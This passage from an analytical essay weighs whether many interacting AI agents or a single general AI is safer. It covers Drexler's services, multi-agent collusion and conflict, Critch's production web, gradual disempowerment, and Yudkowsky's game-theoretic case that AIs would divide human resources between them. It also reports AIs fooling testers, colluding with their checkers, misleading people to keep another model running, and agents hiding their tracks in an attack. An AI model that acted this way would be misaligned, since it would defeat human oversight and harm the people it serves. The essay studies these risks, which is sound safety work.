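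The same project could instead run as separate services, with people deciding what happens after each one.

| Service | What it returns | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Target search | Proteins worth attacking, with the evidence for each | Research directors choose one and fund the work |
| Molecule design | Compounds that might act on the protein | Chemists choose which to make |
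| Toxicity prediction | Likely harms of each compound | A safety board selects compounds for laboratory and animal tests |
| Trial design | A plan for testing the drug in people | An ethics board and a regulator accept or reject it, and patients choose whether to join |
| Trial analysis | Estimates of benefit and harm | The regulator approves or refuses the drug |

The molecule designer has one bounded job. Developers score it on how well its compounds should work, not on whether the regulator approves them, so its training doesn't reward it for influencing anyone. The toxicity predictor can come from a different developer, and its score can depend on how many real harms it catches. If the predictor misses the liver damage, the trial may still reveal it. Patients could be hurt, but medicine already has procedures for this kind of failure.

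People would give up little by keeping these decisions. Drexler points out that law and institutional rules usually require human oversight of such research, so oversight is part of the task. Trials also take so long that a committee meeting adds little delay. This makes medicine a favourable example. Drexler expects competition to push people into handing AI fast tactical decisions, such as missile guidance and financial trading. He thinks they will keep the strategic ones, because an AI that can make an excellent decision can also offer people excellent options. A committee that always accepts the top recommendation has little control, though, so he may be right only about who formally approves the decision.

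The harder problem is coordination. People or an AI must divide up the project, pass results along and notice when the trial contradicts the toxicity forecast. If people do all of this, the project may take longer than it would with a single agent. If an AI does it with the goal of winning approval, that AI becomes the single agent and uses the services as tools.

Drexler's full set of services includes an AI coordinator that runs the others and gives the customer a single point of contact. From the outside, it could look much like a well-behaved general agent. It should be safe because its task is limited. For example, it might draft the next month's work, submit the draft to people and stop. I think this reliance on a limited task is the weakest point in the argument, because many customers would rather hand over the whole project and hear back when it is done.

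### What language models changed

In 2023, after GPT-4's release, Drexler revisited his 2019 argument. He thought his abstract picture still fitted the world fairly well, although the technology was nothing like what he had expected. He had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, but a single language model could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He now thought that general ability makes specialisation easier, because developers can start with a general model and narrow it through further training and instructions.

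Drexler also conceded that language models had weakened one of his arguments significantly, though not decisively. In 2019 he had argued that a single general agent would be more complex to build, since someone would have to put every skill into it, along with the machinery for developing new ones. Language models then showed how one system could hold a very wide range of skills. General agents now seemed easier to build than he had expected, and he thought people would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable.

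He also concedes that a language model can imitate many kinds of people, including bad ones. With the wrong prompt, it might play the part of a power-seeking machine even if its task doesn't require power. The argument that bounded tasks give a system no reason to seek power is less reassuring if the system might seek it without a reason.

Language models cause a further problem for functional transparency. The engineering specialist of 2015 couldn't have planned a fraud, because it had no language and no information about people. A toxicity service built on a general language model has been trained on text about both fraud and people. Most agent products are now built on such models.

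Drexler partly answered this in 2019. A system can have broad knowledge and still do a narrow task. A good translator benefits from knowing about history, law and chemistry, but its job is still to translate. The safety of such a system, however, depends on its training, its instructions and the limits on its access. The specialist systems of 2015 were safe partly because they lacked broad knowledge, and that protection would have held even if their training had gone wrong.

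In 2023, Drexler stated his comparison more strongly than before, writing that developing powerful unitary agents seemed "strictly riskier and more difficult" than developing equally capable arrangements of task-focused agents. He knew of no persuasive argument that unitary agents would be more valuable or safer. He called his alternative an open agency, in which AI systems have separate roles and people can see and direct how work passes between them. He expected failures to be milder because no part has a large, open-ended goal.

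The claim about difficulty looks doubtful now, since developers tend to train a general model first and then build a team from copies of it, as Anthropic did with its research product. The claim about risk is more plausible, but "strictly" makes it very strong because it excludes any added danger from the interactions themselves. Drexler had warned in 2015 that safe components could combine into a risky system.

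### Services that build agents

A world of AI services could still produce a dangerous agent, because a comprehensive set of services would include building one. Drexler acknowledged in 2019 that this would make such agents easier to build, and he expected someone to build them unless others actively prevented it.

Drexler answers that superintelligent agents would arrive in a better-prepared world. In the older scenarios, people face such an agent with nothing comparable on their side, whereas in his they already have superintelligent services for advice and security. Before any hostile agent existed, AI systems would play attackers and defenders in simulated contests, and the designers would give the defenders far more resources than any likely attacker would have. People would then build the defences that had worked in those contests.

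This depends heavily on timing, because the defenders need a period when services are powerful but dangerous agents don't yet exist, and they have to use it well. Drexler himself conceded that general agents had become easier to build, which suggests that this period may be short or may never come. By 2023 he expected the main threat to come from people who were careless, malicious or hungry for power. Dividing AI into services does little to stop them, because they can buy services like anyone else.

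### Governing what passes between agents

Drexler mostly had in mind systems that developers assemble on purpose. Tomašev and colleagues make a related argument about networks that may have no overall designer. They suggest that a system of many agents could be a "more governable substrate" than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate what passes between the agents.

For example, an agent that runs code might need private data held by another agent. Overseers could require all such requests to go through a monitored gateway, where they could delay or refuse a request without understanding why the agent made it. In a single system, the step from needing the data to using it might be a pattern of numbers that no one could interpret. This advantage doesn't depend on each agent being narrow or ignorant, so language models weaken it less than they weaken some of Drexler's arguments.

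Tomašev and colleagues say only that many agents "may potentially" be easier to govern, and much of the advantage depends on the controls in their proposed market. Agents that exchange private messages on the open internet are not easy to monitor. Even in a controlled market, the volume of activity could overwhelm human reviewers, and a capable system might try to manipulate them. Anyone who took over the monitoring system could also switch it off or use it against others.

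They also want every agent to meet safety standards before it enters the market. Each must be aligned, meaning that its aims fit what people want, and authorised overseers must be able to stop it. So they want rules for the group as well as work to make each agent safe. Drexler hopes to avoid part of that work by never giving any one agent broad goals, a more ambitious claim because more has to go right.

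### What the position needs

The case for task-focused systems depends on services being able to compete with a single agent in practice. Drexler defines the two as equally capable, but buyers will also compare cost and speed. If each human decision adds a day to a job that a rival finishes in an hour, companies will be tempted to remove the human decisions and still call the product a service.

Developers also have to keep the limits on each system in place as people use it. A customer who wants an assistant to remember last month's work, learn from it and take on larger projects is asking them to remove several of Drexler's safeguards. A useful service can therefore gradually become a general agent without anyone intending it.

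Even if every part keeps its limits, the whole has to be limited too. For information, Drexler has a good argument, since a group has no facts to work from except those its members have or can infer. Abilities are different. People combine specialists precisely because the group can do things that no member can, and some of those things may be dangerous. (The AI researcher Richard Ngo has a further objection, about the boundaries between modules.)

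The checkers must also make different mistakes. Drexler asked in 2015 which safeguards are independent, so that their effects multiply, and which fail in the same way. Suppose three checkers each miss one dangerous design in ten. If their errors are independent, about one dangerous design in a thousand gets past all three. If all three miss the same designs, one in ten still gets through, the same as with a single checker. The choice of language models matters a great deal, because three services with different names may all run the same model.

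## The case that one system is safer than many interacting agents

Under Drexler's plan, people would have to check a great many services and everything that passes between them. A critic could argue that one general system would be easier to manage, because there would be only one system to test and switch off, and one developer to hold to account. The system would also have no other agents to fight, mislead or conspire with.

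### One system to test and one to stop

According to Tomašev and colleagues, who worry more about networks of agents, a laboratory that trains a single general AI could in principle use standard tests to confirm how capable the system is, study whether its aims fit what people want, correct the faults it finds and add safeguards. The laboratory chooses when to release the system, which gives this work a natural deadline. If the system does harm later, everyone knows who built it.

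A network might have no such deadline. In the patchwork scenario, general ability could build up slowly as agents gain skills, or it could appear suddenly when someone introduces a better program for handing out tasks. If it appeared suddenly, every agent would still pass the tests it passed the day before, and no one would have released a general AI. Tomašev and colleagues would watch for groups that outperform their members and for clusters of agents that keep working together. Testing every combination in advance is impractical, since even 30 agents can form more than a billion teams.

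A single system could still fool its testers by behaving well until its release. But an agent in a network could do the same, and its testers would also have to worry about the rest of the network.

Stopping one system is also simpler, at least while it runs only on its developer's servers. In an open market, thousands of owners would have to switch off their agents, and each would have a reason to wait for the others to go first. A single system becomes harder to stop as people come to depend on it. If hospitals and banks all used one general AI, switching it off would hurt everyone at once, and its developer might hesitate too long.

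Supervision is another reason to prefer fewer agents. Tom Davenport, who co-wrote a book on AI agents, would outlaw large swarms. He argues in *It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) that agents need a person watching them, and that people can keep track of only a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". That figure is a guess, and limiting the number of agents would help less than it seems to, because a single agent that did the work of 10,000 would also do more than anyone could follow. Its overseers would have one record to read instead of 10,000, but that record could be as long as the 10,000 combined.

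### How groups of agents fail

The other half of the case is about dangers that exist only between agents. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), compiled for the Cooperative AI Foundation, lists these dangers. It leaves out any risk that a single AI would pose in essentially the same way, so it is a good guide to the risks that extra agents add. Because it also omits almost all the benefits of having many agents, it can't show which arrangement is safer overall.

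They divide the failures into three kinds, according to what the agents want and whether people want them to cooperate.

| | The agents' situation | What goes wrong | Can it happen under one owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Miscoordination** | They have the same goal | Their actions don't fit together | Yes, and this is where it is most likely |
| **Conflict** | Their goals differ but overlap | They miss an outcome that would be better for some and worse for none | Yes, if the owner gives them different goals |
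| **Collusion** | People want them to compete or check each other | They cooperate at someone else's expense | Yes, if the owner relies on them to check each other |

Miscoordination can be as simple as two cars making way for an ambulance by pulling over to opposite sides. In a small test by Hammond and colleagues, models trained on the driving rules of two different countries failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with two of 40 for models without that training. Miscoordination is probably the least worrying of the three failures, because when all the agents want the same thing, one can announce a plan, the rest can follow it, and none has a reason to lie. Hammond and colleagues expect the problem to shrink as agents get better at communicating, although some decisions will leave no time to talk.

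Making each agent loyal to its user doesn't resolve conflicts between users, and more capable agents could make those conflicts worse. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later. An equally loyal but more capable assistant would book the tables faster. The problem is far more serious when the users are rival armies whose AI advisers recommend escalation faster than anyone can negotiate.

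Collusion is cooperation that people don't want. For example, pricing programs may learn to keep prices high even if their developers never intended it. Collusion between an AI and its checker would be more dangerous, because many safety methods, such as Drexler's use of separate critics and testers, depend on AIs finding fault with one another.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that make these failures more likely:

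- Information asymmetries: agents know things that others don't, so they can bluff or misread each other.
- Network effects: a small change in one agent, or in which agents are connected, can change how the whole group behaves.
- Selection pressures: training and customers' choices can favour agents with bad habits.
- Destabilising dynamics: agents that keep adapting to each other can set off feedback loops.
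- Commitment and trust: agents may be unable to make promises that others believe, or may make threats they can't take back.
- Emergent agency: harmless parts can combine into a group with new abilities or goals.
- Multi-agent security: attackers can use swarms, and one compromised agent can help them reach others.

Most of these factors don't depend on rivalry between agents. Agents that all share one goal can still pass errors to one another or react to each other in a loop.

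Hammond and colleagues chose examples more modest than the extinction stories common in the field. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, are more concerned with harm to a large part of society. They describe a power grid run by many AI agents, in which one mistake could cause a widespread blackout. Such a blackout could be a catastrophe by California's standard, but a single AI running the entire grid could also cause one.

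### The production web

AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that looking for the faulty agent can miss the danger entirely. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) describes processes that tend to reach the same end whichever agents carry out the steps. He compares them to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The person in front can change several times without changing where they eat. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere may even be easier than persuading one person to stay away.

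His main example, the "production web", begins with software that gives managers business advice. The software is so good that managers let it run their staff directly, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies find it quicker to deal with one another than with companies that still wait for people. Before long, automated firms in mining, construction and manufacturing can supply each other with everything they need.

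These firms stop using ordinary banks because the banks are too slow, and regulators lose the payment records they relied on. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so no one has a case against the firms under antitrust law, which focuses on harm to consumers. The firms' boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or only keeping them happy. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms for basic needs and can't shut them down. The firms then use up the farmland, the drinking water and eventually the oxygen.

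Critch tells the story several times with different details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and regulators demand better reports. But some countries relax their rules to attract the new firms and boom, and stricter countries have to copy them or fall behind. The ending is always the same, because competitors replace any firm or country that slows down. Repairing or closing one company would therefore do little good.

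These are stories, though, and Critch wrote all the endings, so their agreement isn't evidence. One can also ask why a company that served its shareholders would let them suffocate. In his telling, the firms' real objectives are opaque networks of numbers that developers tuned for productive business. This sounds like ordinary misalignment, an AI with the wrong goals, which would be just as dangerous in a single system.

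The argument is stronger if the AIs are loyal. Imagine a cement company whose AI chief executive asks the board to approve every large deal. Its rivals' AIs don't ask, and they win the contracts, so the board tells its AI to stop asking. The AI warns that it will make more decisions the board would dislike, and the board tells it to go ahead anyway. Every other board does the same, though all of them wish the others would slow down. Each AI has done what its board asked, yet people have lost control of the industry.

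This version explains well how people could lose control one sensible decision at a time, but it explains extinction less well. If the water were running out, every board would want a deal to stop the damage, and a loyal AI would have strong reason to help arrange one. Extinction would require the boards to fail to agree even then, or to have given up so much control that an agreement came too late.

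### How institutions could stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, also describe how people could lose control without any AI seeking power. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought. Voting and shopping give people some deliberate influence, but the systems' dependence on people may matter more, and we have never seen what happens without it.

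In the economy, people matter as workers and as customers. Kulveit and colleagues put wages at about 60% of US output and consumer spending at about 70%. A company that replaces its staff with cheaper AI gains an advantage, and its competitors have to do the same. People then stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes AI more attractive to employers. As wages fall, people have less to spend, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

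People might still live comfortably for a long time on dividends or government payments while the economy grew, even as their share of economic power shrank. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Early prosperity would therefore be a poor guide to what comes later. In the worst case, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people can no longer afford some necessities.

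Culture has depended on people to pass it on. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, which limited how harmful it could be. If AIs write, recommend and repeat most of what people read and watch, an idea could spread without human followers. It could also change faster than people learn to resist it. Societies took decades to become wary of spam and online propaganda.

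States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil money, whose rulers depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies could be similar. It could also replace police and soldiers with machines, and so lose the people who might refuse an order to fire on a crowd.

Using one of these systems to fix the others may not work. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, that would solve the problem of wages, but citizens would then rely on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profit from automation would also use their money to influence politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues say that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this. Making each AI do what its owner intends would not be enough, since the owners have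 incentives to replace people with AI.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that societies resist when they are heading for disaster. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that worsens the problem and leave out the conflict and organised resistance that would limit it. He cites a historian of war who compared technology to an open door that people can choose not to walk through.

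This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but mostly to explain why it might fail. A general strike is powerful while employers need workers, and much less so afterwards. People would therefore have to resist while they were still useful, which might also be when AI was making many of them richer.

### When restraint is a handicap

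Competition can also work against agents that behave well. In their November 2026 essay *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, Ben Bariach and Harry Law imagine a hundred fishing boats that hear a radio warning about whales. Ninety turn back, while the other ten carry on and return with a full catch. Bariach and Law ask how many boats will turn back next time.

Fishing captains at least have to think about fines and their reputations, but Bariach and Law argue that AI agents don't yet have much of this "social fabric". They compare the agents' position to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which no common power keeps the peace. They call populations of agents "unruly swarms" when the agents' interactions produce behaviour that no one could predict from how each agent was aligned on its own. They still want developers to align each agent, because safer agents usually make a safer group. But some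 agents will always have other values, and the rest will have to compete with them.

How much this matters depends on how much growth owners give up by restraining their boats. Suppose the owners of the ten unrestrained boats can expand their fleets 10% faster each season than the other owners. The restrained boats start with a nine-to-one majority and lose it after about 23 seasons, since 1.1^23 is about 9. If the advantage is only 1%, they keep their majority for about 220 seasons. If the fine exceeds the value of the extra catch, the advantage reverses and the unrestrained boats dwindle.

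For AI agents, a season could be a day if customers switch quickly to whichever agent gets the best results. Even a small disadvantage from restraint could then matter within a year. The calculation also assumes that nothing else changes, but customers might well avoid an agent known for breaking rules. Bariach and Law want people to put as much effort into the rules and incentives that agents share as into the agents themselves.

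### Rivals or many agents?

One reply is that most of these dangers come from competition, which doesn't require many agents. Critch's own "flash war" story is a good example. Two countries each build an AI system to detect attacks and retaliate automatically. One system malfunctions, and the war kills everyone. This takes only two systems, and each could be monolithic. In another version, people decide to retaliate after a false alarm, and everyone still dies.

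The production web doesn't need specialised agents either. Every company in it could run its own copy of one complete general AI, and the boards would face the same pressure to stop checking its decisions. The same is true of gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as a multi-agent risk, because no single agent or event causes it. But an employer can replace its staff with one general system as easily as with a team of narrow ones, and the risk comes from many employers and governments choosing to replace people with AI.

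Critch accepts part of this reply. He is sure that a singleton could also cover the Earth with factories. He claims only that this outcome may be more likely when several powers compete, because competition favours whoever produces fastest. He also notes that some processes of this kind are good for us, and supports a proposal to have organisations compete to find better ways to regulate AI.

Interacting agents can also cause harm without competition between them or their owners. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had one owner and were not in conflict with one another. CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, reports that they divided up the work and hid their tracks.

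The case for a single system therefore looks different when the single system and the many agents are under the same control. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and controls for multi agent systems report* (2026) similarly separates agents whose scope someone has locked down from general-purpose agents under many centres of governance.

Suppose first that one company owns either a single system or an equally capable swarm of agents. In both cases the company is responsible and can in principle switch the system off. It has no reason to let its own agents fight over customers, so most of the argument that competition discourages restraint no longer applies. The exception is if the company keeps copying whichever agents score highest, which would create the same pressure inside the swarm.

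The swarm would still have some dangers that a single agent wouldn't. Its members could misunderstand each other, spread an error, or cover for agents they were supposed to check. An attacker would have more agents to target. The company could test the whole swarm before using it, but those tests would become less informative whenever the agents formed new teams. The company can limit these dangers by fixing which agents may talk to each other.

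Suppose that control is spread among many owners, either through thousands of privately held copies of a general system or through an open market of specialised agents. Owners compete in both cases, so conflict, gradual disempowerment and the penalty for restraint can occur in both. With the general system, no one can recall thousands of copies, so no one can shut it down everywhere. There may also no longer be one responsible developer once owners have retrained their copies in different ways.

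The argument about testing withstands objections better than the others. A developer has to train a general system before anyone can copy it, and so has a chance to test it and decide not to release it. If general ability emerges among agents interacting in an open market, there may be no such chance. A developer can also waste the chance by testing badly or by releasing the system because a competitor is about to release one.

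## The case that the number of AIs matters little

Yudkowsky thinks that whether general AI is one system or many makes little difference to its safety. In his view, a thousand AIs that don't care about people would be no safer than one, and the hard part is getting any AI to care.

### Outvoting a mistaken AI

Yudkowsky's *One or more AIs??* (2004) was a reply to Mark Waser, who wrote to the same mailing list. Waser had imagined a friendly AI that changes its own goals. The change passes the AI's tests but proves catastrophic for people in circumstances no one foresaw. Three other friendly AIs, in close contact with the first, never made the change. They see the danger and outvote the first AI, which goes back to its old goals. Waser argued that good engineers build in redundancy, and that historical experience supports checks and balances.

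Yudkowsky replied by quoting a private letter he had sent to Drexler in May 2003. In it, he argued that we draw a sharp line between individuals and groups because human minds can't merge. When a job is too big for one person, we have to use several because we can't build a bigger person. AIs may not have this limit, so engineers could put the backup parts inside a single AI. He supported this idea with a calculation about messengers.

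Waser had anticipated this. He thought that an AI needed enough internal partitions, and that one with enough of them should count as several AIs. Yudkowsky said he was too busy to explain all his reasons. On this point, they seem to disagree mostly about whether to call the same machine one AI or several.

A more serious weakness of voting is that it can only restore values that most of the voters already have. Three of Waser's four AIs are still friendly when they vote. If all four had started with the same wrong values, they would have voted unanimously for the wrong thing.

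Yudkowsky thinks that groups of people sometimes reach fair decisions because their members already have a sense of fairness. Our ancestors gained from dealing fairly with each other, and we evolved a liking for fairness that we apply even when it doesn't benefit us, much as we still like sugar when we have plenty of calories. An AI that simply calculated how to serve its goals would be fair only to those it had to be fair to. Yudkowsky concluded that getting AIs to treat people well, even when the AIs are far more powerful, is much the same problem "whether N=1000 or N=1".

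### Paperclips and staples

In his example there are two roughly equal AIs, one of which cares only about paperclips and the other only about staples. The following numbers are invented for illustration. Each AI holds 40 of the 100 units of resources, and humans hold the other 20. A war destroys 30 units, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the resources in the fight. The winner takes whatever is left. If the AIs work together, they can seize the humans' share and lose only one unit each.

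| What happens | Paperclip AI expects | Staple AI expects | Humans expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone keeps what they have | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| The AIs fight each other for their 80 units | 25 | 25 | 20 |
| The paperclip AI and the humans fight the staple AI, and the humans get 20 units if they win | 30 | 28 | 12 |
| The AIs divide everything between them | 49 | 49 | 0 |

Both AIs do best by dividing everything between themselves, though neither cares about the other. If humans tried to turn one against the other, the paperclip AI would expect only 30 units from an alliance with them. Even if the humans promised it everything they had, it would expect 42 units, still less than the 49 from dividing everything with the other AI. Rival colonial powers similarly often made peace without consulting their local allies.

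A single AI that wanted both paperclips and staples would start with 80 units and finish with 98, and the result for the humans would be the same.

The bargain depends on the AIs having goals that are different but not opposite. If the second AI wanted as few paperclips as possible, any gain for one would be a loss for the other, and they would have nothing to bargain over. But no one knows how to give AIs exactly opposite goals, and an AI that wanted to minimize paperclips would still have no reason to protect people.

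### When humans can hit back

Suppose now that humans can destroy 10 units of each AI's property if the AIs attack, and that the AIs believe the humans would do it. Robbing the humans would leave each AI with 39 units instead of 40, so neither attacks. Yudkowsky anticipated this and asked why people couldn't make the same threat against a single AI. With these numbers they could, because the single AI would gain 18 units from the robbery and lose 20 to the humans' retaliation, so it wouldn't attack either.

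The number of AIs starts to matter if humans can damage only one AI's property. Suppose they can destroy 10 units of the paperclip AI's property and none of the staple AI's, and that the robbery needs both AIs. A single AI would go ahead, because it would gain 18 units and lose only 10. With two AIs, the paperclip AI would refuse, because it would end up with 39 units instead of 40. The staple AI could offer it 5 units to take part, which would leave both with 44. But if the payment is due afterwards, the staple AI can break its promise once the humans are gone. If the staple AI pays first, the paperclip AI can take the payment, refuse to take part and keep 45.

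Two AIs behave like one towards humans when they can make binding promises to each other. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes the result that Yudkowsky fears, in which many AIs with different goals cooperate well enough to function as one. They might keep each other in check while humans have no check on them. *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* mentions a common argument that AIs could make their promises binding by inspecting each other's code. Today's agents can't easily prove their intentions this way, because no one can yet read a language model's intentions reliably from its parameters.

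### A law that AIs need for themselves

Hanson replies that AIs would need law to settle their own disputes, and that the same law could protect people. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares living among far more capable AIs to retiring abroad. Retirees have few skills to offer and don't need to share the locals' values, as long as the locals respect their property.

The early debate left open whether AIs would make an exception for humans. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson argues that they wouldn't by comparing them to people. Short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but then blond people might be next. Most of us could profit from robbing retirees, but we don't, partly because it would be hard to organise and partly because any of us might be among the next victims.

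This argument needs several AIs, because a single AI has no rivals that could rob it next. Suppose ten equal AIs hold the 80 units, so each has 8. If they rob the humans with the same total loss as before, each ends up with 9.8. But an AI should refuse if it thinks the robbery gives it more than about an 18% chance of later losing everything, since 82% of 9.8 is about 8. Two equal AIs have no majority that could gang up on either of them, so their law is closer to a truce.

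*Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains that a large group can keep such a law going because its members commit to siding with whoever is under attack. Anyone who wants to rob a minority must then recruit a majority in secret, and each new recruit might report the plot. That would be as hard among AIs as among people, unless a few AIs held most of the power. Three AIs with as much power as everyone else combined could organise a takeover much more easily than millions of AIs could.

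Having more AIs doesn't always improve safety. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) considers a world in which AIs keep copying themselves. Their growing population could make resources so scarce that they would have a strong incentive to take the humans' share.

An obvious dividing line between humans and AIs is also dangerous. If every AI expects humans to be the only victims, none will much fear being next, and each will expect the others to join in. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* therefore prefers a wide mix of AIs and human–AI combinations to two distinct groups with separate laws. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly wants people and AIs to live intermingled, so that many natural alliances include both.

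This is sensible advice, but it is hard to think of a clearer line than the one between humans and AIs. Yudkowsky's bargain requires only that one exception. Hanson gives a real reason why many AIs could be safer than one, but whether it would protect us depends on how closely the AIs' property is tied to ours.

An AI might show some restraint even without rivals. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, uses a simple model to argue that an acquisitive superintelligence would stop short of taking everything under surprisingly weak conditions. One idea behind the model is an all-encompassing interest, like that of a ruler who expects to collect taxes for many years and so loses money by ruining the taxpayers. A single AI could have this interest too, so the argument is a hopeful version of the claim that the number of AIs matters little. But the interest helps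 people only while they produce more for the AI than it could produce with their resources.

### Making deals difficult

Drexler, who received the 2003 letter, thinks people can stop AIs from making such deals. He set out the conditions for doing so in his 2019 report and returned to them in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*.

Drexler's AIs answer questions and propose plans for people, and the aim is to get honest answers from systems that no one fully trusts. He would use systems with differing capabilities, knowledge and roles, and have critics compete to find faults in the proposals. The models would stay fixed and have no memory of earlier dealings, so they couldn't return favours or punish betrayals.

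The paperclip and staple AIs are in almost the opposite position. There are only two of them, they can talk freely, and they will have to deal with each other for a long time. Today's agents are somewhere in between.

| What makes collusion hard | Do deployed agents meet the condition? |
|---|---|
| Many systems would have to take part | Sometimes. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents on one problem, but Anthropic's research product starts with a lead agent and several subagents. |
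| One honest system can spoil the plan | Partly. Google's Swarm has an agent that checks the result, but that may leave only one checker to win over. |
| The systems have different histories and aims | Mostly not. Nearly all the products that Staufer and colleagues surveyed rely on three families of models. |
| Communication is limited | It varies. Anthropic's subagents report to a lead agent, while Google's share a message board. |
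| Each decision stands alone, and systems see little of what others do | It varies. A new subagent starts afresh, but agents on a long task may deal with each other many times. |
| The systems don't share knowledge of their situation | Probably not. Models learn from public text, which includes descriptions of these safeguards. |

Developers could improve on this by using training and instructions to make copies of one model behave differently, and by not giving agents memory or a way to exchange messages. But companies often build teams of agents so that the agents can share what they learn. Drexler's conditions suit a panel of critics much better than a team that has to finish a long project together.

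Drexler makes the strong claim that these conditions can "effectively preclude" collusion, even among superintelligent systems. The conditions clearly make collusion harder, but systems much more capable than their designers might find a way to signal each other that no one thought to block. That possibility is hard to test for in advance, so it is a reason for caution about Drexler's plan, though it doesn't prove the plan would fail.

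### A group of copies and a single mind

Collusion should be easiest among copies of one model, because they share a history and may share aims. In *AGIs as collectives*, Ngo (2020) compares a group of general AIs, which may start out identical, with a single AI that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group. Ngo expects such groups because even a developer who trained only one general AI would want to run many copies and let them share knowledge. Unlike Drexler's services, each member of the group is generally intelligent by itself and can switch roles.

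People might find the group easier to understand, because its members need a common language, while the parts of a single AI may develop their own specialised ways of communicating. Developers could also limit how much the members send each other. Donald Hobson, commenting on the essay, points out that this might backfire, because the AIs would compress their messages until they looked like noise.

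A group of AIs would probably be harder to correct than a single AI. Developers can retrain a single AI towards new goals the same way they trained it before, but with a group they also have to work out which agent was responsible for a result. If one agent's first attempts at a new skill get in the others' way, the whole group scores worse, and training teaches that agent to stop attempting the skill.

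A group of AIs could also reorganise itself more easily than a single AI could rearrange its parts, which would help the group improve but make earlier tests less informative.

Ngo is less sure whether a single AI or a group would pursue goals more single-mindedly. Members of a group might have different goals, which would weaken any common aim. But competition between them could also push the whole group towards dangerous behaviour, much as competition between companies makes humans more dangerous to chimpanzees.

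Ngo concludes that the danger depends mainly on how developers train the agents, and that for any given training method it is much less clear whether one system or many agents would be safer. This is close to Yudkowsky's view, but it still gives the number of AIs some importance. If the training goes wrong, it may matter a great deal whether developers have to retrain one AI or a thousand.

Whether copies would need to bargain depends on what they want. Yudkowsky notes in his letter that human goals often refer to the person who has them. Two people who each want to be rich can be rivals, even if they are very alike. Two AIs that each want the world to contain more paperclips already agree, so humans gain nothing from having two of them. Copies that each want to finish their own task are more like the two people, and can be rivals.

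Recent evidence on whether language models are loyal to one another is mixed. In some experiments, models have rated their own writing too generously or misled people to keep another model running, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together. But in its notes from a recent incident, one agent weighed whether to help a peer and wrote that its own task wouldn't benefit, but that the group might find a more generally useful method. That looks more like a calculation about its own task than loyalty to other AIs.

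None of this settles the argument, because the AIs Yudkowsky describes cooperate without caring about each other. A model that protects another might be imitating loyal characters in its training text, and it might still refuse a deal that would harm people.

### How to test whether the number matters

A more direct test would measure what happens to a third party weaker than the AIs. Researchers could give the AIs different goals, put the third party's resources within their reach, and vary the number of AIs while holding their total resources and ability constant. If the third party lost everything to one or two AIs but kept its share among fifty, the number would matter in the way Hanson expects. The third party should also be obviously different from the AIs, since his argument is most likely to fail in that case.

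Researchers could test Drexler's plan by training a model to hide a certain kind of flaw in its work, then comparing three ways of checking that work, each using the same amount of computing: one model with separate internal partitions, several copies of that model, and several models of different origin. If the copies caught more flaws than the partitioned model, Waser would have been right to want more than one AI. If only the models of different origin did better, the benefit would come from their differences rather than their number.

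Good results from today's models wouldn't refute Yudkowsky, who was writing about AIs far more capable than people, but researchers could repeat both tests as models improve. If the weaker player keeps less and less, or the extra critics stop catching flaws that one model misses, Yudkowsky's view becomes more likely. If many AIs keep their advantage even as they get better at making deals with each other, the claim that the number matters little becomes much harder to defend.

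## Does checking each part show that the whole is safe?

Drexler's services and the open market that Tomašev and colleagues propose both depend on people being able to check AI systems one at a time. Such checks make a distributed system safer than a single one only if the parts are easier to inspect than one large system would be, and if knowing that every part passed helps an inspector predict how the parts will behave together.

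### Reading inside a model

Dividing work among agents doesn't necessarily make the parts simple. Each subagent in Anthropic's research product, for example, is a complete language model, and no one can yet explain in detail how such a model produces its answers. Inspecting each agent is therefore much the same problem as inspecting a single system. If all the agents are copies of one model, an inspector has to solve that problem only once, but the problem is no easier.

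Researchers have made some progress on it. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool called the Jacobian lens, which turns a model's internal state into a list of words. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it holds a long list of numbers, or vector, for every word fragment. The researchers calculate how a small change in the vector at one layer would change the vectors at the last layer, for that fragment and later ones. They average the result over a thousand sample texts to get a matrix, J. To read a vector h, they compute

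softmax(W · norm(Jh))

W is the matrix the model uses to turn its last layer into words, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the results into scores that add up to 1. The vector tends to make the model output the highest-scoring words, now or later, even if it never outputs them in this case.

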